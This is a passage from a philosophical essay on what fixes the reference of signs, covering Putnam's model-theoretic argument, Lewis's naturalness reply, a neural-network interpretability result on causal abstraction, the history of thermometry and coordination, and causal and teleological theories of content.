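Putnam used a related argument against what he called metaphysical realism, the view that truth is so independent of human inquiry that even an ideal theory might be false. Putnam (1977), in *Realism and Reason*, asked his audience to imagine a theory that is complete, consistent, simple, beautiful and correct in all its observable predictions. He assumed that the world has infinitely many parts and that the theory implies as much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Model-Theoretic Argument and the Completeness Theorem* sets out the steps that follow:

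1. The theory is consistent, so by Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem it has a *model*, a collection of objects and relations on which all its sentences are true.
2. By the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, a theory of this kind with an infinite model has models of every infinite size. One of these is the same size as the world.
3. The objects in that model may be anything, such as numbers. Pair them one-to-one with the parts of the world, and carry the relations across, as in Newman's recipe.
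4. The result assigns parts of the world to the theory's words in such a way that every sentence of the theory is true.

If truth means truth under this assignment, the ideal theory is true. A realist who thinks it might still be false has to say the assignment is not the intended one. Putnam asked what "intended" could mean, since the assignment already respects every observation and every theoretical principle that anyone accepts.

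More observations would not fix what the signs are about. In *Models and Reality*, Putnam (1980) imagined that inquirers knew the correct value of every measurable physical quantity at every point of space-time with rational coordinates, which is far more than anyone could measure. He showed that some unintended models would still agree with all of these values.

Lewis, in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), pointed out that Putnam's argument depends little on the famous theorems. A consistent theory has a model, and any large enough collection of things can be arranged to copy that model. Lewis credits Newman with anticipating the argument, apart from mathematical details. He also noticed that the theory need not be ideal. If the argument works, almost any consistent theory is true, including bad ones, provided the world is big enough. Lewis called this conclusion incredible and looked for the mistake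 in the argument.

An obvious objection is that Putnam left out causation. On this view, "Nana" refers to the cat because the cat, not the cherry, is causally connected to people's uses of the name. Putnam answered that it is as puzzling how "causes" can refer to one particular relation as how "cat" can refer to cats. Philosophers call this the "just more theory" reply.

The three-object world can illustrate this if we add a fourth object, a spoken utterance of the word "Nana", and suppose that the cat caused it. We also add the verb "caused" to the language, where it is true of the cat and the utterance, in that order. If we shuffle the first three objects as before and leave the utterance where it is, "caused" becomes true of the cherry and the utterance. "Nana caused this utterance" is therefore true on both interpretations, so adding the sentence to the theory rules out neither of them.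 The same would happen with "refers to" or any other word a philosopher might introduce to describe the link.

According to PhilPapers, Putnam thought radical indeterminacy of reference was an absurd result to which metaphysical realists were committed, and he did not accept it himself. His remedy at the time was to explain how we understand a sentence by what would verify it, without appealing to a relation between words and a wholly independent world.

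### Constraints that nobody has to state

Lewis's main reply, which he credits in part to Michael Devitt, is that Putnam confused an interpretation that makes the sentences describing a constraint true with one that conforms to the constraint. If the causal constraint is correct, whatever "Nana" refers to must have caused the utterance. On the shuffled interpretation, "Nana" refers to the cherry, which did not cause it. The shuffled interpretation therefore violates the constraint, even though it makes the sentence "Nana caused this utterance" true.

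Putnam could ask what the word "caused" refers to in this reply. Lewis admits that the realist cannot win this exchange, because any answer uses more words and invites the same question about them. But he thinks this comes from the rules of the debate. The realist may still have correctly described the constraint that fixes reference, even though that constraint also fixes what the words of the description refer to. As Lewis puts it, "truth is one thing, winning disputations is another". Here too, what fixes reference is a separate question from how to check what a word refers to. Horsten also calls Putnam's move inadmissible in *Having an interpretation* (2010).

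Lewis did see a more serious motive for Putnam's reply, which is the natural thought that language is a human convention, so any rule of reference holds only because speakers have somehow stipulated it. A stipulation is one more thing that speakers say or think, so it would be as open to reinterpretation as the rest. Lewis concluded that this picture of reference must be wrong, and that speakers' intentions do not settle what they refer to, or even which rules determine it.

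He explained the error with the example of a detective who introduces the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders. This works because "murder" and the other words in the description already have referents. Putnam's argument treats the whole vocabulary as if speakers had introduced it all at once, to stand for whatever would make their total theory true. No words would then already have referents to limit the choice, so nearly anything could serve as the referents of the new ones.

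This reply defeats Putnam's claim that no further constraint is possible, but it doesn't identify the constraint. Causation is the usual proposal, but utterances, like the beliefs Davidson discussed, have many causes, so saying that an utterance refers to whatever caused it is not yet an account of reference. Horsten also reports a defence of Putnam according to which any notion of causation people can understand is too weak to fix reference. Philosophers who want to explain reference by causes, functions or correspondences that a system exploits therefore still have to say which ones matter and why.

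### Privileged properties

Lewis's main constraint, which he adopted from G. H. Merrill, is that some candidates are better suited to be referents than others because of what they are like. Merrill had recommended this proposal to realists, though he was not a realist himself. Lewis did not rely on causation for the constraint. He thought that when causes matter to reference, this is usually because speakers describe the referent partly in causal terms, and descriptions are open to Putnam's reinterpretation.

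There are vastly more classes of things than anyone has words for, and most are arbitrary, such as one containing a sparrow, a left shoe and some of the coffee in a cup. Other classes, such as the electrons, group things that are objectively alike. Lewis calls these classes elite, and later writers usually call them *natural*. The most natural properties are those that physics aims to discover, such as mass and charge. Cats and pencils are less natural, but still far more so than the arbitrary classes. According to *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, a referent is more natural the shorter its definition in terms of perfectly natural properties. The correct interpretation is the one that best balances the naturalness of its referents with making what speakers say true.

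This deals with most shuffled interpretations. In the actual world, a permutation that sent each cat to a different cherry would make "cat" true of a miscellaneous selection of cherries, and "is on" true of pairs with nothing in common. It also means a theory can again be false, because an interpretation that makes it true may need referents too unnatural to qualify. Lewis applies the account to thought first and to speech only through thought, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics* notes. It therefore bears on what beliefs are about as well as what words are about.

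Putnam called this idea "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". Newman had considered something close to it in 1928, when he asked whether Russell could limit his claim to important relations. He thought importance would then have to be a basic, unanalysable feature of the world, and found this absurd. Lewis accepted much the same consequence. He argued that physicists already claim to discover which properties are special, so the people who depart from science are those who treat all classifications as equal. He also insisted that the referents must actually be natural, because if speakers merely added a theory of naturalness to their other beliefs, the word "natural" could itself be reinterpreted.

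Lewis's proposal leaves some indeterminacy. W. V. Quine had asked what rules out taking a foreign word for rabbits to refer to undetached parts of rabbits, or to brief stages of them, and Lewis conceded that these seem only a little less natural than rabbits, if at all. Naturalness also cannot decide between interpretations that differ by a perfect symmetry. Van Fraassen describes a geometrical sphere whose points are all alike, so nobody could single one out as the north pole. If a permutation preserved all the natural properties and relations in the world, as a rotation does on such a sphere, the original and permuted interpretations would score the same on Lewis's measure. Williams (2005) argues that the proposal is well motivated rather than ad hoc, but severely limited.

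### Asking the question in one's own language

Van Fraassen thought no such metaphysics was necessary. Putnam infers that the theory is true from the existence of an assignment that makes it true. That inference is invalid for a theory in one's own language. Suppose someone holds a theory on which there are infinitely many samples of water, when there are only finitely many. Some assignment makes the theory true by letting "water" stand for something else. But "water" in this person's language stands for water, so the theory is false.

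Putnam would ask how a speaker knows that "water" stands for water. Van Fraassen replies that people must be able to describe the things in the world to specify any assignment of words to things, including Putnam's, and that if they can describe those things, they can also say which assignments are wrong. For example, anyone who can use the word "cat" can reject an assignment on which it stands for cherries.

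Van Fraassen calls statements such as "'cat' denotes cats" *pragmatic tautologies*. An English speaker cannot coherently deny them, even though they are not necessary truths, since English might have developed so that "cat" denoted rats. He imagines Piet, a Dutch speaker studying English, who asks in Dutch whether "cat" is a word for *katten*. Piet has a real question and can answer it only by investigation. Jane, an English speaker, hears the question as "Is 'cat' a word for cats?" and can only say yes. Van Fraassen thinks philosophers who worry that their own words might have the wrong referents have mistaken Jane's question for Piet's.

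This is a good answer to a speaker who has begun to doubt whether "cat" refers to cats, because the speaker uses the word in the ordinary way to express the doubt. But it doesn't explain how the word came to refer to cats. Horsten asks how children establish reference when they learn a first language, and how societies did so when they developed languages. Young children refer to things long before they could describe an interpretation of their language, which is evidence against van Fraassen's assumption that people have an interpretation only if they can describe it. Horsten answers his question by appealing to social practices in which people point at things, pass names on to each other and defer to experts. Van Fraassen would classify this as an empirical matter. Horsten agrees that it may largely be one, but sees no sharp line between empirical and philosophical questions.

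Van Fraassen's answer also does not extend to signs that nobody uses as a language. He grants that Putnam's argument applies to anthropologists who have only recordings of an unknown language and cannot settle what its words refer to by repeating its sentences. Researchers who study the internal states of an artificial neural network are in a similar position, because they do not already speak a language in which those states are words.

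### Aligning any algorithm with any network

A neural network computes its output in layers, and each layer's activity is a long list of numbers. Researchers often want to know whether a network solves a task by a particular algorithm, such as comparing two items and then using the result. One method, *causal abstraction*, requires the activity to match the algorithm's variables and to affect the output in the same way. If researchers change the part of the activity that supposedly encodes a variable, the output must change just as it would if they changed that variable in the algorithm.

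To find that part, they use an *alignment map*, a reversible function that translates each layer's activity into a new set of numbers. They assign some of these numbers to each variable in the algorithm. They run the network on one input, replace the numbers for a variable with those from another input, translate the result back into the layer's activity and let the network finish. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of such swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm would give.

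Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is empty if the map may be arbitrarily complex. Any algorithm for a task can then be aligned perfectly with any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different activity in every layer, so no information about the input disappears.
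- In every layer, some pattern of activity would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough suitably ordered parts to match the order of steps in the algorithm.
- The network solves the task, so its outputs agree with the algorithm's.

The second assumption lets a map recover the exact input from the activity, and the third lets it set the activity to produce whatever output the algorithm requires. Together, these assumptions let the map supply the structure that researchers hoped to find in the network, much as Newman's recipe supplies relations to fit a drawing. Sutter and colleagues compare this to extreme overfitting. They argue that the second and third assumptions are close to what happens in practice, and prove that, ignoring numerical rounding, the second almost surely holds for newly initialised transformers (the type of network behind most language models). They also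 acknowledge that either assumption can fail in some settings.

Their result is stronger than Newman's in one way, because the test involves causes. The researchers intervene on a real network and observe the changes in its output, but if they can choose any map, this evidence still does not fix what the internal states encode.

The experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that cannot do the task. In the first task, a small network received four items and had to decide whether the first two matched each other if and only if the last two did. Sutter and colleagues compared trained networks, which were more than 99 percent accurate, with networks whose connections still had their random starting values. With the most complex maps, an algorithm that checks both pairs separately reached over 80 percent interchange accuracy on the random networks. On the trained networks, the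 relevant variables seemed easier to find in early layers than in the third when the maps were linear, but this difference vanished with non-linear maps. One algorithm, which carries the first item forward, stayed at around 50 percent with every kind of map. The researchers attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps, since the network's activity does seem to contain that item.

The second task used Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Each model read a sentence in which two people, say Juana and Kristi, find a mango and Kristi then gives it to someone. The model had to continue with "Juana". The algorithm under test has one internal variable that records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. But non-linear maps achieved 100 percent interchange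 accuracy on untrained, randomly initialised models of every size. The largest model began to master the task only after about 3,000 training steps, whereas an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect alignment from the start of training.

A *linear* map can only rotate or reflect the space of activity, so it cannot build a complicated lookup table. The theorem does not cover maps restricted in this way, and a search for a good one can fail. In the largest Pythia model, linear maps came close to perfect alignment only at the end of training, and their accuracy rose at roughly the same time as the model's ability to do the task. We would expect this if the maps were detecting something the model had learned.

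The restriction assumes, however, that networks encode information in linear subspaces (the *linear representation hypothesis*). There is evidence that some networks encode some information non-linearly, and a linear search could miss it. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task too. Sutter and colleagues find it intuitive that the linear results support the hypothesis, but say they cannot justify this formally. Like naturalness for Lewis, the linear restriction makes some candidates eligible and excludes others before anyone checks how well they fit. Unlike Lewis's natural properties, it rests on a hypothesis about a particular kind of system, which evidence about how a network's later layers use its earlier ones could support or undermine.

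Another way to limit the maps is to test them on new material. The non-linear maps worked on held-out examples of the usual kind. But when Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with entirely different names, its accuracy was low. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names rather than a general way to read the order of names.

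## How thermometers were tested without a separate measure of temperature

A thermometer's scale is also a mapping, from the heights of a column of liquid to numbers. Early makers had to choose among many such mappings without any other measure of temperature. They and their successors still found evidence against some of the candidates, so thermometry is a useful example of testing a mapping without independent access to the quantity it measures.

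To make a simple thermometer, a maker marked the liquid's height in melting ice as 0 and its height in boiling water as 100, then divided the space between into a hundred equal parts. The last step assumes that the liquid expands by the same amount for each degree. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang reports how three liquids compare when people treat them all this way. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, reproduces his figures in degrees Celsius:

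| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Mercury, alcohol and water thermometers agree at 0 and 100 only because their makers set them to. When mercury reads 50, alcohol reads 44 and water reads 26. If temperature is a single quantity with definite intervals, at most one of these liquids expands evenly with it.

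### Why a thermometer seems to need a thermometer

Chang calls this difficulty the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means relating to laws). Nobody can see a temperature, so people infer it from something they can see, such as the height of the mercury. The inference relies on a law that gives the temperature for each height. Testing that law requires knowing both the heights and the temperatures, but measuring the temperatures requires a thermometer that already works.

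This is the comparison argument applied to a single quantity. It is easier to deal with in this form because someone who doubts a mercury thermometer can still trust rulers and eyesight, and can still recognise ice.

The boiling point of water was at first an unreliable fixed point for thermometers. Granados Mateo (2026), in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, reports that in 1776, when the Royal Society in London appointed a committee on the subject, the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water. Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to expel the dissolved air. The water then reached 112.2°C before it boiled, explosively. Investigators eventually found that steam at a specified pressure was a more stable reference than the water. They could establish this without knowing whether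 any thermometer's degrees were equal, because an instrument with uneven degrees can still show that two readings differ.

### Stipulation, simple laws and theory

One solution is to stipulate a standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains that the Austrian physicist Ernst Mach argued in 1896 that there is no fact about which fluid expands most evenly until people choose one as the standard. The American physicist Percy Bridgman went further in 1927 and identified each concept with the operations for measuring it. On that view, mercury and alcohol thermometers measure two different quantities, so their different readings don't conflict. But if temperature is defined as whatever a mercury thermometer shows, a mercury thermometer can never misrepresent it, and trying to build a more accurate one makes no sense.

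A subtler kind of stipulation is to choose the instrument that makes the laws of physics simplest. Suppose a heater warms a block so that a mercury thermometer rises by 25 degrees every minute. A water thermometer in the same block would rise by 5 degrees in the first minute, then by 21, 31 and 43 in the next three. The law of heating is simpler in mercury degrees, which is a reason to prefer mercury. Henri Poincaré, who took this approach to the measurement of time, thought such preferences reflected convenience, not facts about nature. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, objects that conventionalists neglected the experiments that limited scientists' choices, and that they treated changes of standard as arbitrary, when scientists usually adopt a new standard because they think it is more accurate.

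De Luc tried to find the true scale by experiment. In 1772 he reasoned that a mixture of equal amounts of freezing and boiling water must have a temperature halfway between them, and he used mixtures in other proportions to calculate other temperatures. On his scale water boiled at 80 degrees, so the midpoint was 40. In the equal mixture his mercury thermometer read 38.6, olive oil 37.8, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2. Mercury came closest to 40, and he concluded that nature had provided it for making thermometers.

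De Luc's calculation of the temperature of his water mixtures assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree. The English chemist John Dalton, who thought heat was a fluid called caloric, denied this and inferred that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc thought. The French mineralogist René-Just Haüy held a different caloric theory, which implied that they were colder. Settling the matter would have required measuring how much heat water absorbs per degree, which again takes a thermometer. Pierre-Simon Laplace later derived from caloric theory that the volume of a gas at constant pressure is a true measure of temperature. His conclusion was close to the modern one, but physicists have since abandoned caloric theory.

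### Regnault's test

Henri Victor Regnault, a French experimentalist, published results in 1847 that depended much less on theory. He tested whether thermometers of one type agreed with each other when he varied details of their construction, a property he called comparability. He did not try to show that any thermometer gave the true temperature. If two mercury thermometers give different readings in the same bath, at least one is wrong, whatever the true temperature is.

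Mercury thermometers failed the test at high temperatures because their readings depended on the kind of glass. When an air thermometer read 350°C, mercury in crystal from Choisy-le-Roi read 360.5°C and mercury in ordinary glass read 354°C. Air thermometers agreed much more closely. Regnault filled two of them with air at different densities and compared them up to about 340°C, and they never differed by more than 0.3 degrees.

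Regnault's test assumes what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real physical property has no more than one definite value in a given situation. Chang thinks neither logic nor experience can justify this principle. Bridgman could have rejected its use here by saying that the two kinds of glass defined two kinds of temperature. The disagreements Regnault found between thermometers therefore count as errors only if we already assume the instruments measure the same thing.

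Regnault also used mercury thermometers inside his air thermometers to measure the temperature of the air in some thin connecting tubes. He had just shown that mercury thermometers were unreliable, but the tubes held so little air that an error in its temperature hardly affected the result, and mercury and air thermometers agreed well at moderate temperatures. More importantly, he was testing whether the final readings agreed, and they probably would not have if the mercury thermometers had been badly wrong.

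The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that an experiment tests a group of hypotheses together, so a failed prediction does not show which of them is false. If De Luc's mercury readings had not matched the temperatures he expected for his mixtures, he could have blamed the mercury or his assumption about the heat that water absorbs. Regnault assumed so little about heat that he could have blamed a failure on little except the type of thermometer. Chang calls this strategy minimalist overdetermination, where *overdetermination* means finding the same quantity in more than one way to see whether the answers match.

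But Regnault's test could have failed to single out one type of thermometer. Several types might have passed while disagreeing with each other, or none might have passed. Passing does not establish accuracy either, because instruments of the same type can share a fault. Carefully made water thermometers, for example, might agree with each other perfectly and all read 26 when mercury reads 50.

### Correcting a standard with its own results

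Comparing different types of instrument makes a shared fault less likely. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank, and his critics used methods such as timing how long a hot object took to cool. According to NYU, Chang thinks each of the critics' standards was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was their agreement with each other. Claude Pouillet used an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and an electrical instrument made of bismuth and copper to measure the freezing point of mercury. They all gave results around −40°C, although nobody had established that any of them was reliable at such temperatures.

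Chang calls the longer process *epistemic iteration*. Investigators start from an inherited standard, use it to build a better one, and then use the new standard to correct the old. People first trusted thermoscopes, which show changes of temperature without numbers, because the liquid rose and fell roughly in line with what they felt. They then used thermoscopes to correct those feelings. For example, a cave feels colder in summer than in winter, but a thermoscope shows that it is warmer in summer.

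The Scottish physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, took the process further by defining temperature without reference to any particular substance. On his 1854 definition, the ratio of two temperatures is the ratio of the heat that a perfectly reversible engine takes in at one to the heat it gives out at the other. Nobody can build such an engine, but NYU's notes explain that a thermometer filled with an "ideal" gas would give the same values. To find out how far real gases depart from the ideal, Thomson and James Joule forced them through a narrow opening. An ideal gas would stay at the same temperature, while a real one usually cools a little. They calculated that an air thermometer reads about 299.6 degrees when the temperature on the absolute scale, counted from the melting point of ice, is 300.

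Joule and Thomson had used ordinary thermometers to work out this correction to ordinary thermometers. Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier later dealt with this by repeating the correction. For an ideal gas, pressure times volume equals a constant times the absolute temperature, or *pv = RT*. For a real gas, they wrote *pv = (1 − φ)RT*, where φ is a small correction that depends on pressure and temperature. The procedure is:

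1. Treat the air thermometer's reading as the absolute temperature *T*.
2. Use this value and the results of the Joule–Thomson experiment to estimate φ.
3. Put φ into the gas law and recalibrate the thermometer.
4. Repeat with the corrected readings.

This works because φ is small, about 0.0005 near the boiling point of water at normal pressure. If the temperature used to calculate φ is wrong by one degree, the corrected temperature changes by only slightly more than a thousandth of a degree. Chang adds that investigators have to show that the corrections shrink for each gas and that different gases give the same values. The calculation also depends on thermodynamics, so it cannot by itself show that thermodynamics is true.

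### Coordination and calibration

Bas van Fraassen treats thermometry as a case of the *problem of coordination*, which is how to connect a theoretical term such as "temperature" with procedures that measure it. Tal describes this problem as circular, because testing a theory of temperature takes reliable measurements, but judging whether measurements are reliable takes some theory of temperature. In van Fraassen's view, nobody can answer "what is temperature?" and "what counts as measuring it?" separately, so scientists refine their answers to both together. One can follow this process by looking back with today's theory or by considering what investigators knew at each stage. The process seems unjustified only to someone who demands a starting point that presupposes nothing.

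The connection also differs from the mappings in Newman's and Putnam's arguments, where both collections of objects are given in advance. According to *The experimental psychology behind coordination*, the German philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach held early in his career that when physicists coordinate equations with things, only the mathematical side is fully defined beforehand. In thermometry, deciding which readings count as the same temperature is part of working out what the numbers are supposed to match.

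Tal's work focuses on calibration, in which scientists model how an instrument interacts with its surroundings and use the model to correct its readings. This requires distinguishing instrument readings from measurement outcomes, as Luchetti explains in *From successful measurement to the birth of a law*. A reading is a state of the instrument, such as the length of the mercury column in a thermometer under someone's arm. An outcome is a claim about the thing measured, such as that the person's temperature is 37.5°C. To get from the reading to the outcome, scientists need a scale, a law and estimates of likely errors. The same reading can therefore support different outcomes if they model the process differently.

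*Epistemic loops and measurement realism* (Isaac, 2019) summarises Tal's main example, the atomic clock. The definition of the second refers to a caesium atom at absolute zero, where nobody can observe one, so scientists use models to correct for the difference between that ideal and real clocks. They calculate Coordinated Universal Time retrospectively as a weighted average of many clocks, giving more weight to those that stayed close to previous averages. Tal concludes that the stability of Coordinated Universal Time is, in the first instance, a regularity in how the instruments behave, and that nobody can divide it into a human contribution and a natural one.

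### The shape of the Earth

Tal's clocks depend on well-established physics, but scientists can also make progress when they disagree about the basic theory. *The Epistemic Privilege of Measurement* (Ohnesorge 2023) describes early attempts to measure the Earth's ellipticity, the difference between its equatorial and polar radii as a fraction of the equatorial radius. In the 1670s Jean Richer found that a pendulum clock set in Paris lost about two and a half minutes a day in Cayenne, near the equator, so gravity was evidently weaker there. Isaac Newton used his theory of universal gravitation to calculate an ellipticity of about 1/230. Christiaan Huygens thought it absurd that all particles attract each other, and calculated about 1/578.

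Giovanni Domenico Cassini and his son Jacques distrusted all such theories and surveyed the ground. They found that an arc of the meridian in northern France was 97 toises (about 190 metres) shorter than a corresponding arc in the south, which would make the Earth longer from pole to pole than across the equator. John Desaguliers, an ally of Newton, replied that the two arcs were next to each other and should differ very little in length. The survey's likely errors were larger than the difference the Cassinis had found.

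Desaguliers did not need to assume Newton's theory of gravitation to show that the survey was too weak a test. Better surveys compared arcs much further apart and confirmed that the Earth is flattened at the poles, but they gave different values for the flattening. According to the nineteenth-century historian of science William Whewell, arcs in Peru and France gave an ellipticity of nearly 1/314, while arcs in Peru and Sweden gave 1/213. By the late nineteenth century, results from surveys and gravity measurements had converged on about 1/298.

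In an earlier paper, *Pluralizing measurement* (2022), Ohnesorge argues that coordination problems are harder when scientists have less control over what disturbs their measurements. He recommends adding methods that rely on different physical effects. For example, a hidden mass of dense rock affects pendulum measurements and surveys differently, so comparing the two can help locate the source of an error.

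### Whether agreement shows that something is there

Realists hold that instruments often agree because they respond to the same facts. Isaac defends a modest version of this view using Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a mole, which is a standard amount of a substance. Jean Perrin calculated the constant from the random motion of small grains in a liquid. Robert Millikan calculated it from the charge of the electron, and for him the same random motion was only a nuisance. Both assumed that matter consists of particles, so Isaac does not count their agreement as evidence for that, but neither assumed the constant's value. Early results often agreed only to within an order of magnitude, but by 2014 scientists knew the constant to at least nine significant figures.

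Isaac infers that successful measurements reveal "fixed points", stable features of the world with definite distances between them on a scale. Scientists can often save a classification by redrawing its boundaries, as they can with the category of planets, but they can't adjust the distance between two numbers on a scale in the same way. Mercury in different kinds of glass gave different readings, and no decision by Regnault could have removed the difference. But agreement between thermometers is good evidence only if they also respond to changes, since two thermometers stuck at 50 would agree perfectly.

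Coherentists think a measurement is justified by how well it fits with other measurements and theories. Chang accepts that standards improve, but not that they do so by getting closer to a truth that already existed. He writes that the "real" values of an abstract concept such as absolute temperature come into being only through a successful way of measuring it. Van Fraassen likewise denies that anyone could inspect nature, theory and measurement independently and see whether they match.

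Coherentists are right that nobody compares readings with bare temperatures, but it doesn't follow that the readings are about nothing, for the reason David gave against the comparison argument. Coherentism also has trouble explaining why air thermometers passed Regnault's test and mercury thermometers failed it, since he applied the same standard to both. A realist can say that changing the density of the air in an air thermometer made little difference to how it responded to temperature, while changing the glass in a mercury thermometer made more. This explanation is not a proof, since instruments can also agree because they share a bias.

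Agreement is weaker evidence about *which* property the instruments measure. The forum post *on inventing temperature and the realness of properties*, which discusses Chang's book, suggests that agreement matters because it points to a common cause. It adds that the instruments might track distinct properties that correlate over the tested range, though this is less likely if their designs differ greatly and they agree over a wide range. Even then, agreement does not determine the right scale. If every thermometer showed absolute temperature raised to the power 2.7, they would agree just as well, and the main objection would be that the laws of physics became more complicated. Choosing among such scales requires something like the simplicity that conventionalists appealed to or the naturalness that Lewis appealed to.

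### From instruments to minds

Psychologists face the coordination problem when they measure minds from outside. *Statistics is not measurement* describes this as having to justify the assumption that a procedure measures a particular property when there is no independent way to measure it. Tal doubts that repeated correction will work as well for questionnaires about well-being as it did for thermometers. What counts as well-being is partly an ethical question that depends on context, and making everyone answer the same narrow questions can leave out what researchers want to know.

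The case is even harder to apply to a mind's own representations. But a person can do something like what Regnault did, such as touching a stick that looks bent in water, so the lack of a separate measure does not by itself prevent a mind from detecting error.

But Regnault already assumed that his thermometers measured the same property of the same bath. If two brain states differ, one may be wrong about something they both represent, or each may be right about something different. As with the gauge and the dipstick in the truck with two tanks, comparing them cannot show which is the case unless something else already determines what each is about.

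## Theories that ground aboutness in causes, functions and structure

Facts could determine what a brain state is about without anyone inspecting them, as with the sealed wire in the two-tank truck. Philosophers who think so have looked for such facts in the state's causes, its function, and how its relations to other states match relations in the world.

Theories that ground aboutness in causes, functions and structure are the main reply to the demand for a separate check on what a sign stands for. They answer the constitutive question of what makes a sign stand for something, and leave checking what it stands for to ordinary investigation. To avoid circularity, the facts they use must be ones that a scientist could describe without mentioning meaning.

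Philosophers often test such theories on the frog. Some cells in a frog's retina fire when a small dark thing moves through one part of its view, and the frog then shoots its tongue at that spot. The small dark thing is usually a fly, but a frog will also snap at a pellet flicked past it, and it seems natural to call this a mistake. It is a mistake if the firing is about flies or food, but not if the firing is about small dark moving things, because the pellet is one.

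### Information, learning and function

Fred Dretske's account of 1981 started with information. Papic, in *The Persistence of Indeterminacy*, gives his definition. A signal *r* carries the information that a source *s* has the property *F*, for a receiver who already knows *k*, if and only if

P(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1, while P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1.

Footprints in fresh snow make it certain that someone has passed, which was not certain before. The connection between a sign and what it indicates must also hold because of a law of nature. A thermometer carries no information about a distant room that always happens to be the same temperature as its own, since a change in the distant room would not affect the reading.

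Information of this kind cannot be false. If pellets sometimes make the frog's cells fire, the firing carries at most the information that there is a fly or a pellet, which is true when there is only a pellet. Anything else that sets off the cells, such as a passing shadow, can be added in the same way, and then the frog is never wrong. Jerry Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*, and Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, say any good theory of representation has to address it.

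Replacing certainty with probability does not help. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, observes that a distant bird is more likely to be an eagle or a crow than to be an eagle. A theory on which a state is about whatever it makes most probable would therefore favour long lists of alternatives over single kinds. It would also favour nearby causes over distant ones, because the frog's cells correlate better with patterns of light on the retina than with flies. An animal may also do well to rely on a weak correlation when it concerns a predator.

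Dretske tried to allow for error by separating a learning period from later use. While a child is learning to recognise cows, only cows set off the relevant state, and this gives the state its content. If a horse on a dark night later sets it off, the child is wrong. Papic reports three objections from Fodor. The first is that nothing in principle marks the end of the learning period. The second is that innate concepts have no learning period, so the account would not cover the frog if its response to flies is innate, as philosophers usually assume. The third is that a horse on a dark night would probably have set off the state during the learning period too, had one been there. In that case the child seems to have learned to detect either cows or horses in the dark, and the later thought is true.

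In 1986 Dretske turned to biological functions, using the example of bacteria that sense the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere these bacteria swim north, away from oxygen-rich water, which is toxic to them. Their southern relatives swim south for the same reason. If someone moves a southern bacterium to the north, it swims towards the toxic water. Dretske suggested that the bacterium's magnetic receptors have the function of indicating where the oxygen-free water is, so in the wrong hemisphere they misrepresent this. But he saw that their function could also be to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they do correctly in either hemisphere. The frog's cells raise the same difficulty. Evolution may have given them the function of indicating flies, food or small dark moving things, and their response to the pellet is an error only on the first two options.

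Dretske's later theory gives functions to states that an animal acquires by learning from reward. In an example of Shea's, an animal learns to reach to the right when a light comes on, because doing so gets it a peanut. The light carries information about many things, but only the information that there was a peanut on the right explains why the habit took hold. On Dretske's view, that is the content of the animal's new internal state. This is a better way to choose among correlations than a learning period with an arbitrary end, because the reward determines which correlation matters. However, the theory covers only learning by reward, so it does not apply to a frog that never had to learn to snap.

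### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution to the disjunction problem relies on how the causal connections depend on one another. Both cows and horses seen on dark nights can cause a person to think *cow*. Fodor proposed that the thought is about cows, and not about cows or horses, because the horses' connection to the thought depends on the cows' connection to it. If cows did not cause the thought, horses would not either, since they cause it only when the person mistakes them for cows. But if horses stopped causing it, perhaps because the person bought a torch, cows would still cause it. The dependence is asymmetric, and the thought is about the cause whose connection does not depend on the other. Nobody has to test for this dependence, and the theory does not need a learning period or a biological function.

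The theory implies, surprisingly, that a frog makes no mistake when it swallows a dark pellet instead of a fly. If all flies turned white, frogs would stop snapping at them but would still snap at dark pellets. If instead the cells stopped responding to small dark moving things, frogs would snap at neither flies nor pellets. The cells' connection with flies therefore depends on their connection with small dark moving things, and not the other way round. So the firing is about small dark moving things, which include the pellet.

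It is hard to stop at small dark things, because the connection with them depends in turn on patterns of light on the retina. Fodor's answer for people was that they can detect cows by sight, sound, smell or hearsay, so their thoughts of cows do not depend on any one pattern at the senses. This answer helps less with a frog, which has few ways of detecting anything, so its cells might turn out to be about its own retina.

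A more basic worry is why the dependence holds. Horses would not cause the thought unless cows did, and the natural explanation is that the thought means *cow* and the person has misapplied it. If so, the dependence results from the thought's meaning and cannot be what gives the thought its meaning. Fodor could reply that he needed only a sufficient condition for a thought to be about cows, stated without mentioning meaning, and did not have to explain why anything satisfies it. That reply is consistent, but it only partly answers the question of what gives a thought its meaning.

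### Producers and consumers

Ruth Millikan starts from how a representation is used, not what causes it. On her account, a sign stands between a *producer* that makes it and a *consumer* that acts on it. Her theory belongs to *teleosemantics*, a family of theories that explain content by natural functions. Shea illustrates the theory with honeybees. A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances, and other bees watch and fly off to forage. The direction of the dance varies with the direction of the nectar, and the time spent waggling varies with the distance. Two seconds of vertical waggling might mean nectar 400 metres away in the direction of the sun.

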